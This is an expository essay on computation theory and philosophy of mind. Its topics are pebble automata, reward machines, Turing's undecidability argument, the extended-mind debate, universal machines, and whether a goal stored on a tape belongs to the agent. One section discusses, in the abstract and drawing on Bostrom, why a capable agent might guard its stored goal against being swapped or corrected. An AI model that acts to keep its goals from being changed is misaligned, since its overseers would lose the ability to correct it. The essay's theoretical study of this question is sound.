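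Lothar Budach proved that no finite automaton, however many states it has, can search every maze of this kind. Hoffmann (1981), in *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths*, dates the result to 1975. Any single maze is easier, since builders who knew its plan could put the whole route into an automaton made for it.

The result changes if the automaton has pebbles, markers that it can drop, recognise and pick up again. According to *Tight bounds for undirected graph exploration with pebbles and multiple agents* (Disser, Hackfeld and Klimm, 2018), Shah proved that five pebbles were enough, Blum and Sakoda reduced this to four, and Blum and Kozen to two. Hoffmann then proved that one pebble is not enough, so two is the minimum.

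Two pebbles can help in arbitrarily large mazes because a pebble stores information by its position. In a maze with a million junctions, one pebble's position carries about 20 bits, as much as the lamp agent's internal memory, and in a larger maze it carries more. According to *Algorithms for maze searching*, a section of a textbook on planning, Blum and Kozen's strategy is guaranteed to find any object the agent can detect on reaching it, even though the agent has no map at the end. The record the agent needs during the search exceeds the automaton's memory, although the goal itself, "Find the lamp hidden in this maze", is short.

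A finite-memory agent with a fixed number of pebbles cannot explore every network. Rollik proved that every finite team of finite-memory agents fails to explore some network without compass directions, where the passages at each junction have only local numbers. The same limit applies to pebbles, because a pebble can do no more than an extra agent could. Disser and colleagues showed that an agent with constant memory needs on the order of log log n distinguishable pebbles to explore every such network of up to n junctions, and that this many are sufficient. Without pebbles, it needs on the order of log n bits of internal memory.

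The method uses the network as a tape. With a small memory of a bits, an exploration algorithm due to Omer Reingold can reach a number of junctions that is exponential in a. Pebbles placed along this walk have so many possible positions that a fixed number of them can store several times as many bits as the original memory. The agent uses these positions as the working tape of a Turing machine and runs the same algorithm with more memory, reaching more junctions, then repeats the process. Exploring n junctions takes about log n bits, and the memory multiplies in each round, so about log log n rounds are enough. Each round adds a fixed number of pebbles, so squaring the number of junctions adds only a constant number of pebbles.

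Disser and colleagues also prove a result that resembles Turing's note of instructions. For any explorer with s states, there is one with six states and log₂ s extra pebbles (rounded up) that follows the same route, making at most three moves for each of the original's. It carries some of the extra pebbles and leaves the rest at the junction, and the set it carries represents the original's current state. An explorer with 20 bits of memory could therefore be replaced by one with six states and 20 extra pebbles. The transition table would not become correspondingly simple, because it would still have to cover each of the 1,048,576 sets of pebbles the new explorer might be carrying.

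### Goal specifications with memory

Memory can help specify an agent's goal as well as help the agent act. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and in the simplest setting the reward depends only on the latest state and action. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, can also reward a sequence of events, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to the office. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads a label for each event, changes state and outputs a reward. The agent chooses its actions based on both the state of the world and the state of the machine.

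A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot specify goals that involve unlimited counting. In an example from *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023), an agent moves around a grid and sees the letter A some number of times, N, before a B replaces it. After seeing the B, the agent has to see the letter C exactly N times. No reward machine can express this task because N has no upper limit.

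Bester and colleagues add a counter to the machine. The counter goes up by one at each A and, after the B, down by one at each C. When it reaches zero, the machine gives a reward of 1. Two working states are enough for any number N of A's. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any Turing machine, roughly because the tape on each side of the head can be coded as a number. For learning, Bester and colleagues put a fixed upper limit on the length of an episode, which also limits the counters, so their agents face a large finite problem.

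Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a stack, a store in which only the top item is directly accessible. In one of their tasks, an agent must find treasure in a maze and then return by the same route. The machine puts each step of the outward journey on the stack. On the way back, it removes the steps one at a time and checks that the agent reverses each one.

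The different kinds of memory allow different goals:

| Machine that specifies the reward | Memory besides its states | A goal it can specify |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | none | fetch the coffee, then deliver it |
| Counting automaton with one counter | one number | see C as often as A |
| Pushdown reward machine | one stack | retrace a route of any length |
| Counting automaton with two counters | two numbers | repeat a pattern of any length in the same order |

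The lamp task shows the difference between the last two rows. A stack returns the last item first, so a pushdown reward machine could check lamp rows of any length if the agent had to set the lamps in reverse order, but not if the agent had to follow the original order. A single stack can check only context-free languages, and the strings that consist of a pattern, a marker and an exact copy of the pattern do not form one. Two counters can handle either order. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) also extends the range of inputs, with reward machines that accept strings and numbers, whereas counting automata accept only true-or-false observations.

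A richer specification can make the agent's task much harder. If its policy is a table with an entry for every possible stack, the table grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If each step adds at most one of four directions, there are about 1.5 trillion possible stacks after 20 steps. Counters do not always avoid this problem. Varricchione and colleagues cite a proof that any counting machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s is followed by its reverse must have exponentially many combinations of counter values. As with the lamps, this is because the machine has to be in a different configuration after each possible first half.

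But the agent may not need to see the whole stack. Varricchione and colleagues also define policies that use only the top k symbols. On the way back from the treasure, the top symbol alone determines which way to go, so the agent has to distinguish only five cases: the four directions and an empty stack. They prove that such a policy does as well as one that uses the whole stack if situations that differ only below the top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. A small policy can therefore follow a goal specification with unlimited memory when the specification presents the relevant part of that memory at the right time, as the strip does for the lamp agent.

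### Goals that stay out of reach

A tape does not help with every goal. Turing's proof concerns machines that are supposed to print digits forever. He calls a machine circle-free if it does so and circular if it prints only finitely many. Every machine has a number that encodes its table. Suppose some machine D could determine, for any number, whether that number encodes a circle-free machine.

We could then use D to build a machine, H, that runs D on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When D accepts a number, H simulates the machine with that number. If this is the r-th machine D has accepted, H prints that machine's r-th digit. D always finishes, and a circle-free machine always produces another digit, so H never gets stuck and is itself circle-free.

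But H also has a number, which it will eventually test. D must accept this number, because H is circle-free. H must then find the r-th digit of its own output, where r is the position of the digit it is about to print. To find it, H simulates itself up to the same point, where the simulated H must do the same, and so on without end. H prints nothing more, so it is circular after all. This contradiction shows that D cannot exist. Turing allows D to use a tape, so more storage would not avoid the contradiction.

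Turing then defines a sequence whose n-th digit is 1 if n is the number of a circle-free machine and 0 otherwise. The definition is precise, but no controller with a tape can set an endless row of lamps to match the sequence. Turing thought it might be possible to calculate any given number of its digits, though not by a uniform process. After calculating enough of them, one would need "an essentially new method" to get more.

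A tape can still help with some uncomputable goals if the agent is allowed to correct its mistakes. One such goal is an endless row of lamps in which lamp n should be lit if machine n ever prints a 0. The agent can leave all the lamps dark at first, simulate more and more machines for more and more steps, and go back to light a lamp whenever its machine prints a 0. Each lamp will eventually be right and stay right, although the agent has no general way to tell which dark lamps will stay dark. For the row that matches Turing's sequence, every method leaves at least one lamp that ends up wrong or keeps changing for ever.

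Almost every preference order over infinitely many states still has no description when an agent has a tape, and even the goals that the agent can reach are impossible to catalogue. A complete list of the computable sequences exists, but no agent could write it out, even with unlimited paper and time. Turing considers an argument that no such list exists, because changing the n-th digit of the n-th sequence in any list would give a new computable sequence that is missing from it. This argument wrongly assumes that the new sequence is computable. To compute it, a machine would have to pick out the circle-free machines, which no machine can do.

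These limits apply to goals that the controller and the marks on its tape determine at some moment. If the agent keeps seeing new lamps, a controller that copies each one as it appears will reproduce whatever endless pattern they form, even an uncomputable one, because the environment supplies the pattern.

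## The view that a stored goal need not be the agent's goal

### Functional integration

The lamp agent can produce any pattern it has recorded on its strip of paper, but that pattern need not be its goal. Similarly, a library may contain a complete plan for flooding a valley, but flooding the valley is not the library's goal, and it need not be the goal of someone who reads the plan.

Bostrom allows for this view in his 2012 paper. He writes that a set of motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes for the agent to "have" it. He doesn't define integration, and adds only that it would require processing power and perhaps intelligence. Presumably he means that a goal must affect what the agent decides. The library fails this condition because it makes no decisions. The lamp agent meets at least a weak version of it, because changing one digit on the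 strip changes one lamp.

The weak version implies that too many things have goals. A player piano's notes depend on the holes in its paper roll, but few people would say that the piano wants to play the tune. So integration must require something more. Philosophers have argued at length about what that is, though mostly in the case of beliefs rather than goals.

### Otto's notebook

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* distinguishes the claim that a person's surroundings help determine the content of her thoughts from the claim that the physical things that carry that content can lie outside her body. Philosophers call the second claim the extended mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) defend it with a story about two people who hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there.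 Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too.

We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto, because the entry in his notebook guides his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. We could instead say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many", as would explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

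They list four features that make the case so clear:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are less sure that the last condition is necessary, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Access also doesn't have to be perfect. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps.

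The lamp agent meets most of these standards. It never sets a lamp without reading a digit, each digit is under its head when it needs it, and it acts on every digit it reads. Past endorsement is doubtful, because the controller copied whatever it read and could not have done otherwise. But Clark and Chalmers wrote these standards for a man who clearly already has beliefs. The standards can help us locate a belief or goal once we have some reason to attribute one, but they can't show that a four-state controller has any.

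### From beliefs to desires and intentions

Clark and Chalmers place only Otto's belief in his notebook, and explain his walk by that belief together with an ordinary desire to see the exhibition. They come closest to an external goal when they mention a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals, which they suggest one might construe as "a case of extended desire". Colombetti and Roberts note that the later debate also concentrated on beliefs and other cognitive states, although Chalmers raised the question of extended desires in 2008.

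The argument does not carry over directly to goals, because endorsing a goal takes more than endorsing a fact. If Otto reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and trusts the entry, he believes it. If he reads "I want to see the exhibition" and trusts that entry, he believes that he wanted to see the exhibition when he wrote the entry, but he may not want to go now. For a goal, automatic endorsement has to mean that the entry moves him to act. The lamp controller meets this stronger condition because its table connects each digit to a switch.

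Heath and Anderson (2009), in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, apply the idea of the extended mind to intentions. They argue that people get things done less by willpower than by arranging their lives so that they need little of it. Someone who means to run every morning can put her running shoes in front of the coffee maker, and someone who wastes time online can remove the bookmarks. Ulysses did the same kind of thing when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Their view would explain why new college students, who have just lost the routines, places and parents that used to keep them on task, procrastinate much more than the general public. The students' procrastination is weak evidence of how they work elsewhere.

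In these examples the person has already formed the intention. Heath and Anderson define procrastination as putting off an unpleasant task despite knowing that the delay will make things worse and having reason to expect regret. Because of this regret, they say that the procrastinator in some sense preferred to do the task all along. Anderson (2013), in *Extended will, procrastination, and executive autonomy*, accordingly links the extended will to executive autonomy, the ability to carry out one's chosen intentions. The runner knows her goal and needs help to act on it, whereas the lamp controller acts readily but needs the strip to supply the pattern. The extended will is therefore weak support for the claim that a goal itself can be outside the agent.

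One of their examples, David Allen's system of personal organisation *Getting Things Done*, is closer. People write down everything they are not currently working on, divided into next actions, in an external system they trust. A user might forget a project completely until it comes up on the list. It still seems to be her project, because she would recognise it and would regret losing it. The lamp agent follows the strip, but it has no such attitude to its pattern and could not regret setting the wrong lamps.

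### The coupling-constitution objection

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, the neurons that lead to a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it.

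In their view, we need to know what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on convention. A thought about a tree is about the tree without anyone having to agree that it is, unlike a stop sign, which means "stop" because people have agreed that it does. They also argue that, on the available evidence, these processes take place in brains and not in tools.

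The objection is sound against any argument from coupling alone, but Clark and Chalmers also argue that the notebook entry does for Otto what memory does for Inga. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding. In a passage quoted in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark finds it "almost unintelligible" to ask whether a mere part of a cognitive system, such as a neuron or a pencil, is itself cognitive. Another post, *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), quotes his suggestion that coupling mainly establishes ownership. Dense interaction helps to explain, for example, why the two halves of a brain count as parts of one system. The post responds that owning a thing does not settle whether it is a mere tool or does cognitive work.

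Clark's suggestion helps more with goals than with beliefs, because ownership is a large part of the dispute about goals. But the same answer still applies. Even if close coupling makes the strip the lamp agent's own, the strip may be only a list rather than a goal.

The condition about content does not apply only to tapes either. The marks on the strip mean "on" and "off" only because of how the builders designed the controller. But the same is true when an agent stores the pattern in 1,000 internal bits, unless those bits meet some natural condition on meaning that the marks do not. If derived content disqualifies the strip, it probably disqualifies the internal bits too, so neither agent would have the pattern as its goal.

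### Whether external memory is memory

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, rejects the premise that notebooks and memories do the same job, and argues that external memory is not a kind of memory. He compares the four features of Otto's case with research on human memory and finds that human memory shares only constant access. At any moment, people cannot retrieve much of what they have stored. They store relevant things that they never believed, and when they retrieve something they judge whether to accept it. Their memories also change, because storing and retrieving are partly reconstruction. Michaelian concludes that biological memory serves to construct useful representations, including representations of possible futures, whereas people design notebooks to preserve information unchanged.

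Michaelian points out that this does not refute the extended mind. If we found a store like Otto's notebook inside someone's head, we would count its work as cognitive, and by Clark and Chalmers' principle its location shouldn't matter. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, thinks the mistake came earlier, when Clark and Chalmers pictured Inga's memory as a kind of notebook. He suggests remembering may be better understood as a type of action.

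Exact preservation is an advantage for the lamp pattern, because the pattern is arbitrary. Michaelian thinks external memory is well suited to keeping faithful copies and to storing material unrelated to anything the person already knows. But the difference he describes matters for integration. He quotes the philosopher John Sutton, who observes that notebook entries play no part in thinking while they are merely stored, whereas on some models of the brain stored items continually influence processing. For example, someone who has resolved to save money may hesitate over an expensive meal without recalling the resolution. A goal on a tape can affect the agent's decisions only through the square under the head, so if the lamp agent's strip held two incompatible patterns, the conflict would have no effect unless the controller read both.

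Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, agrees with Clark and Chalmers that Otto's written records and Inga's memories play relevantly similar roles, but concludes that neither Otto's stored belief nor Inga's is part of the mind, because the mind consists only of experiences and of attitudes that are active at the time. The account covers desires as well as beliefs, so if it is right, a goal that an agent has merely stored is not part of its mind, whether it is in the head or on paper. A drawback is that people in dreamless sleep would have no goals.

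### Control memory and tape memory

In his thesis, Wells distinguishes tape memory, which consists of the marks on a Turing machine's tape, from control memory, which is held in the machine's state. This distinction makes the question of ownership more precise. His example is a machine that checks whether the brackets in a string are balanced. When it finds a closing bracket, it crosses it out, enters a new state and moves left to look for the partner. It never meets a closing bracket in that state, yet if it reaches a blank square, it reports an error because a closing bracket has no partner. The state is thus an implicit memory of the bracket for as long as the machine remains in it.

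The lamp agent stores the pattern in tape memory, but its control memory determines whether it is carrying the pattern out. While the controller is rewinding the strip, it passes over a 1 without changing the lamps. In its Set state, it reads the same 1 and switches a lamp on.

The goal might therefore belong to the controller, which uses the tape as a tool. It might instead belong to the tape, with the controller as only an instrument, or to the two together. We can test these answers by interfering with the tape.

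### Swapping, removing and handing over the strip

Suppose the agent has recorded pattern A, A is no longer visible, and the controller is about to rewind. Someone then swaps the strip for one that holds pattern B. The controller rewinds the new strip, sets the lamps to B and stops. Its internal state before the swap would have been the same if it had recorded B, so nothing in the controller distinguished A from B. If A was a goal, it did not belong to the controller alone.

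Clark and Chalmers imagine a similar pair, Otto and Twin Otto, who are identical from the skin in, except that Twin Otto's notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. They say the twins have different beliefs, and each walks to a different street. By the same reasoning, two identical lamp controllers with different strips have different goals. However, Twin Otto wrote his mistaken entry himself, while a stranger supplied pattern B. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone had tampered with, and give no answer. If a goal has to come from past endorsement, the agent is now carrying out a pattern that isn't its own, but if the pattern's present role is enough, the agent's goal has changed from A to B.

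Perhaps the controller's real goal is to copy the strip onto the row, and A and B are only means to it. Clark and Chalmers would presumably say this explanation has one step too many. But it predicts what the agent does after the strips are swapped, which "it wants A" does not. Even the longer explanation slightly overstates the controller's goal. If the swap comes after 500 lamps, with the head at the corresponding place on the new strip, the first half of the row will match A and the second half B. The controller will then stop without going back to correct the first half, even though the row doesn't match the new strip, because it is disposed only to set one lamp at a time.

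If someone replaces the strip with blank squares, the controller moves right, reads another blank and stops, with every lamp dark. It is then in the same state as after a finished job. A shopper who loses a list usually knows that there was one and may go back for it, but this controller will not resume even if someone puts the strip back. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of a brain would. But removal is a poor test of which part has the goal, because the agent would also fail without its power supply, which has no share in the goal. A strip in a drawer sets no lamps, however, which counts against the view that the goal belongs to the tape alone.

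If a second controller with the same table takes over strip A, in the same state and with its head on the same square, it completes the row exactly as the original would have, much as one of Turing's clerks could take over from another. Bostrom suggests that if software agents could swap memories and copy themselves, it might sometimes be better to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies. On that view, the second controller continues the same agent.

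But if we give the strip to a controller that switches lamps on at 0 and leaves them off at 1, every lamp will be wrong. The starting state matters too, as Wells notes of his bracket machine. If a controller of the original design starts in Set at the right-hand end of the strip, it will match the first lamp to the last digit and then stop. The strip does not determine a goal by itself, because its marks affect the lamps only through a controller's table.

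These results suggest that this particular pattern belongs to the controller and strip together. The strip supplies A, the controller supplies the tendency to act on it, and changing either can change the lamps' final pattern. Clark and Chalmers similarly regard Otto himself as a coupling of a biological organism and external resources. But they require the coupling to be reliable, and a controller that receives a new strip from a stranger every day does not meet that condition. Such a controller is more like a servant with one standing order, and the patterns belong to whoever supplies the strips.

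### Whether the agent would guard its tape

There is an argument that the lamp agent has no reason to guard its strip, even though, as Bostrom points out, agents usually have reason to preserve their final goals. The argument is based on how the controller works, not on observations of real agents.

An agent's reason to protect a goal comes from the goal itself. A future in which the agent pursues B is worse by the standard of pattern A. The controller has no such standard. It acts on the digit under its head, and it does this equally well with either strip. It therefore has no reason to prevent a swap unless its table or tape provides one. Wells remarks that a simple Turing machine could not even be said to know that it has a tape.

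The builders could add a safeguard to the table. While the controller records the pattern, it could use its 18 spare bits for a checksum, a number that it updates with each digit by a reversible rule. On the way back, it would undo the updates using the digits it now reads. If the strip is unaltered, the number returns to its starting value at the left-hand end, and the controller sets the lamps. If the number differs from its starting value, the controller stops.

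With a suitable rule, the checksum catches any single altered digit, and a random replacement strip of the same length has one chance in 262,144 of passing. The checksum cannot recover the lost pattern, and a forger who knew the rule could still get past it, because 2^982 patterns share each checksum. But the controller now rejects nearly every pattern except the one it recorded, which is a crude form of Clark and Chalmers' requirement that a record come from past endorsement. The checksum also puts a small part of the goal inside the controller.

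The safeguard could instead be an instruction on the tape to let nobody alter the tape. A universal machine would resist changes for as long as that instruction remained. If someone managed to replace the whole tape, the instruction would be gone, and the controller would follow the new tape just as readily.

If the goal belongs to the controller and strip together, the pair may have a reason to prevent the swap, since A will otherwise not come about. But a reason affects behaviour only if some part of the system can recognise the threat and respond to it, and a four-state controller cannot. Bostrom's claim concerns agents intelligent enough to see what would serve their goals, and he expects them to recognise such reasons more often as their intelligence increases.

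A more capable controller, or one with a planning program on its tape, could predict the effects of a swap. Its response would depend on how its goal refers to the pattern. If the goal is to set the lamps to A, and its plan contains a copy of A, it has reason to keep anyone from changing the strip. If the goal is to make the lamps match whatever is on the strip, the pattern is only a subgoal. Bostrom restricts his argument to final goals because intelligent agents routinely revise their subgoals. An agent with this second goal has reason to keep a strip, but not necessarily this one. It may also have reason to change the strip, since replacing every 1 with 0 would make the strip match the dark lamps without the agent touching a switch.

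## What the fixed controller must already contain

Marks on the lamp agent's strip can affect what the controller does next but cannot change its transition table, so the table must already contain whatever makes the marks work as instructions.

### Three claims about controllers and tapes

Someone who says that a tape removes an agent's limits may mean any of these:

- For every computable task, some controller with a tape can do it.
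- One particular controller can do every computable task, provided that the right description is on its tape.
- Any controller can do every computable task, given the right tape.

The class of Turing machines is Turing-complete, which means that for each computable task we can choose a transition table that performs it. Turing also proved that a universal machine exists, so a single fixed table can perform all of these tasks if we change what is written on the tape. But not every controller can do this, even with an unbounded tape.

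The lamp agent's controller is a counterexample. No marks we put on the strip beforehand will make the agent show every pattern it sees in reverse order, because nothing in the controller's table lets it treat a mark as an instruction to do so.

The claim about one controller is also less trivial than the lamps might suggest. The copying controller can already produce all 2^1000 patterns from suitable strips, but whoever writes the strip has to compute the pattern first. A universal machine can do some of that computing itself. Suppose we want lamp n to be on exactly when n is a prime number. The copying controller needs all 1,000 digits, while a universal machine needs only a short program that tests for primes, and the same program would work for a million lamps.

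### Opposite goals from one strip

If we exchange two actions in the lamp controller's Set state, it inverts the pattern instead of copying it:

| Digit on the strip | Copying table | Inverting table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switches the lamp on | leaves the lamp off |
| 0 | leaves the lamp off | switches the lamp on |

Given the strip 101, the inverting table produces "off, on, off". The two tables are otherwise identical, but if we identify an agent's goal with the pattern it reliably brings about, the two controllers have opposite goals when given the same strip.

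We could try to move this choice onto the strip by making the first digit a flag, with 0 for "copy" and 1 for "invert", and adding a state that reads the flag before the agent starts on the row. The flag would then determine which pattern appears, but only because the table treats 0 as "copy". Another controller could treat it as "invert". We could add a second flag to specify how to read the first, but then we would need a rule for reading the second. However many flags we add, the table must contain a rule for reading at least one mark that the strip doesn't supply.

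The table can also determine the whole pattern. A 20-bit controller has room for 1,000 Set states, one for each lamp, and its builders can decide separately whether each state copies or inverts its digit. With suitable choices, they can make any given strip produce any given pattern. We therefore cannot tell from the strip alone how much of the pattern it contributes.

### How a universal machine follows a description

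A universal machine needs no new table because it treats another machine's table as data. Its tape holds a description of that machine, the machine's current state and a copy of the machine's tape. As *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) points out, the description needs marks that separate one instruction from the next and one state from the next.

T_Simple, the two-state machine that writes 0101…, has a short description. If we call its states A and B, we can write its table as "A00RB; B01RA". The first entry means that in state A, on reading 0, the machine writes 0, moves right and enters B. A universal machine could carry out this description as follows:

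1. It finds T_Simple's current state, A, and the symbol under T_Simple's head, 0, on its own tape.
2. It searches the description for an entry that begins with A0.
3. It follows the rest of the entry: it writes 0 on the copy of T_Simple's tape, moves the marker for the head one square right and replaces A with B.
4. It goes back to the description and looks for an entry that begins with B0.

*Universal Turing Machine (Minsky's version)* describes a universal machine as an interpreter that carries out one rule of the machine it imitates on each pass through its main loop. The universal machine's own states record only its place in the loop. It can imitate a machine with far more states than it has because it can write those states' names on the tape.

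The copying and inverting tables are now just two descriptions, so swapping one for the other reverses the final pattern without changing the universal machine's table. A different universal machine might read either description differently, but for any two universal machines, a fixed translating program lets one follow descriptions written for the other. The choice of universal machine therefore adds at most a fixed number of symbols to a description, however long the description is.

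A textbook universal machine only reads and writes its tape. To see a pattern or turn on a lamp, an agent also needs sensors and switches, and its controller's transition table must connect them to particular squares or symbols on the tape. A program on the tape cannot operate a switch that the table doesn't connect.

### How small a universal machine can be

Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal Turing machine could be, measured in states and symbols. *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009) presents machines with 15 states and 2 symbols, 9 and 3, 6 and 4, and 5 and 5. The 15-state machine's transition table has 30 entries. Each entry needs one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move and four for the next state or a halt, so the table fits in 180 bits. The machine's current state takes four of the lamp agent's twenty bits and leaves sixteen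 unused.

These machines work less directly than the interpreter above. They imitate a bi-tag system, which repeatedly removes one or two symbols from the front of a string and adds the result of a rule at the back. Neary and Woods prove that bi-tag systems can imitate any Turing machine. The rules are at the left of the tape and the string is at the right. Each symbol of the string is a run of marks whose length gives the position of its rule, so the machine finds the rule by counting. It crosses off one mark, goes left to cross off one place in the list of rules, and comes back for the next mark. When the marks run out, it has reached the right rule. It copies the rule's result to the end of the string, then restores everything it crossed off.

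This counting is slow. These machines take on the order of t^6 steps to do a job that another machine does in t steps. For a job of 3,000 steps, that is about 7 × 10^20 steps, before constant factors. Larger universal machines take only on the order of t^2 steps.

Some machines are too small to be universal. For every machine with two states and two symbols, three states and two symbols, or one state and any number of symbols, an algorithm can determine from the starting tape whether the machine will halt. If such a machine could imitate all others, halting when they halt, the same algorithm could determine whether any machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

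These limits apply to a single tape that is blank apart from a finite input. Neary and Woods (2011), in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, also survey machines that get more help from their surroundings:

| What the controller works with | Some of the smallest universal machines |
|---|---|
| one tape, blank apart from the input | 15 states and 2 symbols; 5 states and 5 symbols |
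| one tape, with a fixed word repeated endlessly on one side | 4 states and 5 symbols |
| one tape, with fixed words repeated endlessly on both sides | 6 states and 2 symbols; 2 states and 4 symbols |
| four tapes, one of them a loop that holds the program | 1 state and 2 symbols |

A repeated word helps because a small universal machine usually marks the program as it reads it and must restore it afterwards. If the program repeats forever, the machine can move on to a fresh copy and does not need rules for restoring the old one. In 2007 Alex Smith proved that a machine with two states and three symbols is universal if its tape starts with an endless pattern that never repeats. Such a tape makes it harder to say that the controller does the computing.

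### Executing a program and pursuing a goal

The idea of a universal machine may extend to goals. The writer Liron Shapira calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as its input and choose actions that effectively steer the future towards it. Shapira notes that early arcade games each had their own circuits, whereas nearly every device now runs a program on a general-purpose chip. He expects AI to converge in the same way on systems that can pursue whatever goal someone specifies.

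The difficulty is the word "effectively". A program specifies each step, and a machine executes it correctly if it follows every step. A goal specifies only what counts as success. An agent that acts at random will eventually reach any goal that it can reach by luck and cannot make permanently unreachable, but nobody would call it good at pursuing goals. Shapira accepts that such an agent is a degenerate case and that goal-completeness comes in degrees, whereas a machine is either universal or not.

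One objection to the idea is based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every search method does equally well on average over all possible functions it might optimise. If goals are arbitrary functions, then no agent could be better than a random one at pursuing goals in general. Shapira replies that the comparison should cover goals someone might plausibly have. A more basic reply is that the theorems apply only when the searcher learns about the function solely by trying things out. If every lamp pattern had an unrelated score and the agent could learn a score only by setting the pattern, no method would beat guessing. But the lamp agent has a description of its target on the strip, so it can reach any of the 2^1000 targets without searching.

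Many goals come with a test but no list of steps. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, discuss a result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff about problems where a checker can recognise a correct solution. A single universal solver U can solve every such problem, in a time bounded by

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x),

where A is the best solver for that kind of problem, T_A(x) is the time A takes on problem x, and ℓ(A) is the length of A's description in bits. Roughly, U runs all possible programs side by side, giving each additional bit of length half as much time, and checks whatever they produce. A program of length ℓ(A) gets about one part in 2^ℓ(A) of the time, which is where the factor comes from.

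The factor does not depend on the problem, so in one sense a small fixed controller can already pursue every checkable goal nearly as well as a specialist. But if the specialist takes 100 bits to describe, the factor is about 10^30. Achille and Soatto argue that learning is valuable here because it saves time. In their analysis, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that past data share with the solution, so each relevant bit can halve the time. They warn that systems with unlimited computing power could become "savants" that solve problems by brute force without learning reusable methods.

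Relevant knowledge can be in the controller or on the tape. A universal machine with a good textbook on its tape could solve in minutes a problem it would otherwise never finish, if it also has a program that uses the textbook. The guarantee also holds only if wrong attempts do nothing worse than take time. An agent trying to land an aircraft cannot run through all possible landings and keep the one that passes the test. To search safely, it would need to try them on a model of the aircraft first.

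### Goals that an agent could write for itself

In the cases so far, someone else has written on the tape. An agent could also start with a blank tape and write its own goals. If it works by fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, there is a limit to how complex those goals can be.

The complexity of a string, in the sense due to Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some chosen universal machine. Let M be a deterministic controller that starts on a blank tape and has no input. Its table determines everything it does, so anyone who knows the table and the number t can work out what is on the tape after t steps. The following is therefore a program for that string x: "Simulate M on a blank tape for t steps and print the tape." This program has to contain M's description and the number t, and t takes about log₂ t bits. Hence

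K(x) ≤ K(M) + log₂ t + smaller terms,

where K stands for complexity. The smaller terms cover the fixed instructions for simulating M and a few bits to show where t ends. If the goal is only one stretch of the tape, the program also has to say where that stretch begins and ends, which adds at most about 2 log₂ t bits.

Suppose M's table takes 180 bits and M runs for 10^18 steps, which is about 32 years at a billion steps a second. The base-2 logarithm of t is then about 60. Even with 300 more bits for the other terms, the total is 540 bits. Fewer than 2^541 strings have programs that short, so all the controllers with tables of this size, running that long, could together write less than one in 2^450 of the patterns for 1,000 lamps.

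A tiny controller that counts upwards in binary would eventually write every pattern, but it would typically need around 2^1000 steps to reach a particular one, and log₂ t would by then be about 1,000. The controller would also have written a vast number of other patterns, and nothing in its table would mark this one as the goal.

The bound depends on the size of the table, which can be much larger than the agent's working memory. With two tape symbols, a controller with 20 bits of state has a table of about two million entries of 22 bits each, or about 46 million bits in total. Such an agent could write thousands of irregular lamp patterns on a blank tape without any input, but only because its builders had put them in the table.

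Input removes the limit. Seeing the pattern can add up to 1,000 bits to the complexity of what the lamp agent writes. A camera gives an agent plenty of such information, but the agent's table and tape still determine which of the things it sees, if any, become goals.

Chance can also supply complexity. If an agent tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results, the sequence will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself, but it will be arbitrary. A complex goal therefore has to come from the builders, from later input or from chance.

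The bound limits the length of a goal's description, but a goal with a short description can still be ambitious or strange. For example, setting a row of lamps to the first 1,000 binary digits of pi produces an irregular-looking pattern, but a short program can generate it, so a small isolated agent could write that goal for itself.

### A language model as the controller

Researchers have asked whether a language model can serve as the fixed controller. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that take in a bounded stretch of text, called the context window, and predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, correspond to the transition table. If the model always picks the most likely token and its weights don't change, it is a finite-state machine with an enormous number of states.

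Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to imitate Neary and Woods' machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. He connected the model to an external memory that stores strings under names, including one name for each square of the tape. Fifteen of the stored strings are prompts, one for each state. In each cycle, ordinary software fetches the current prompt and inserts the symbol under the simulated head. The model then replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt, and the software stores these in memory.

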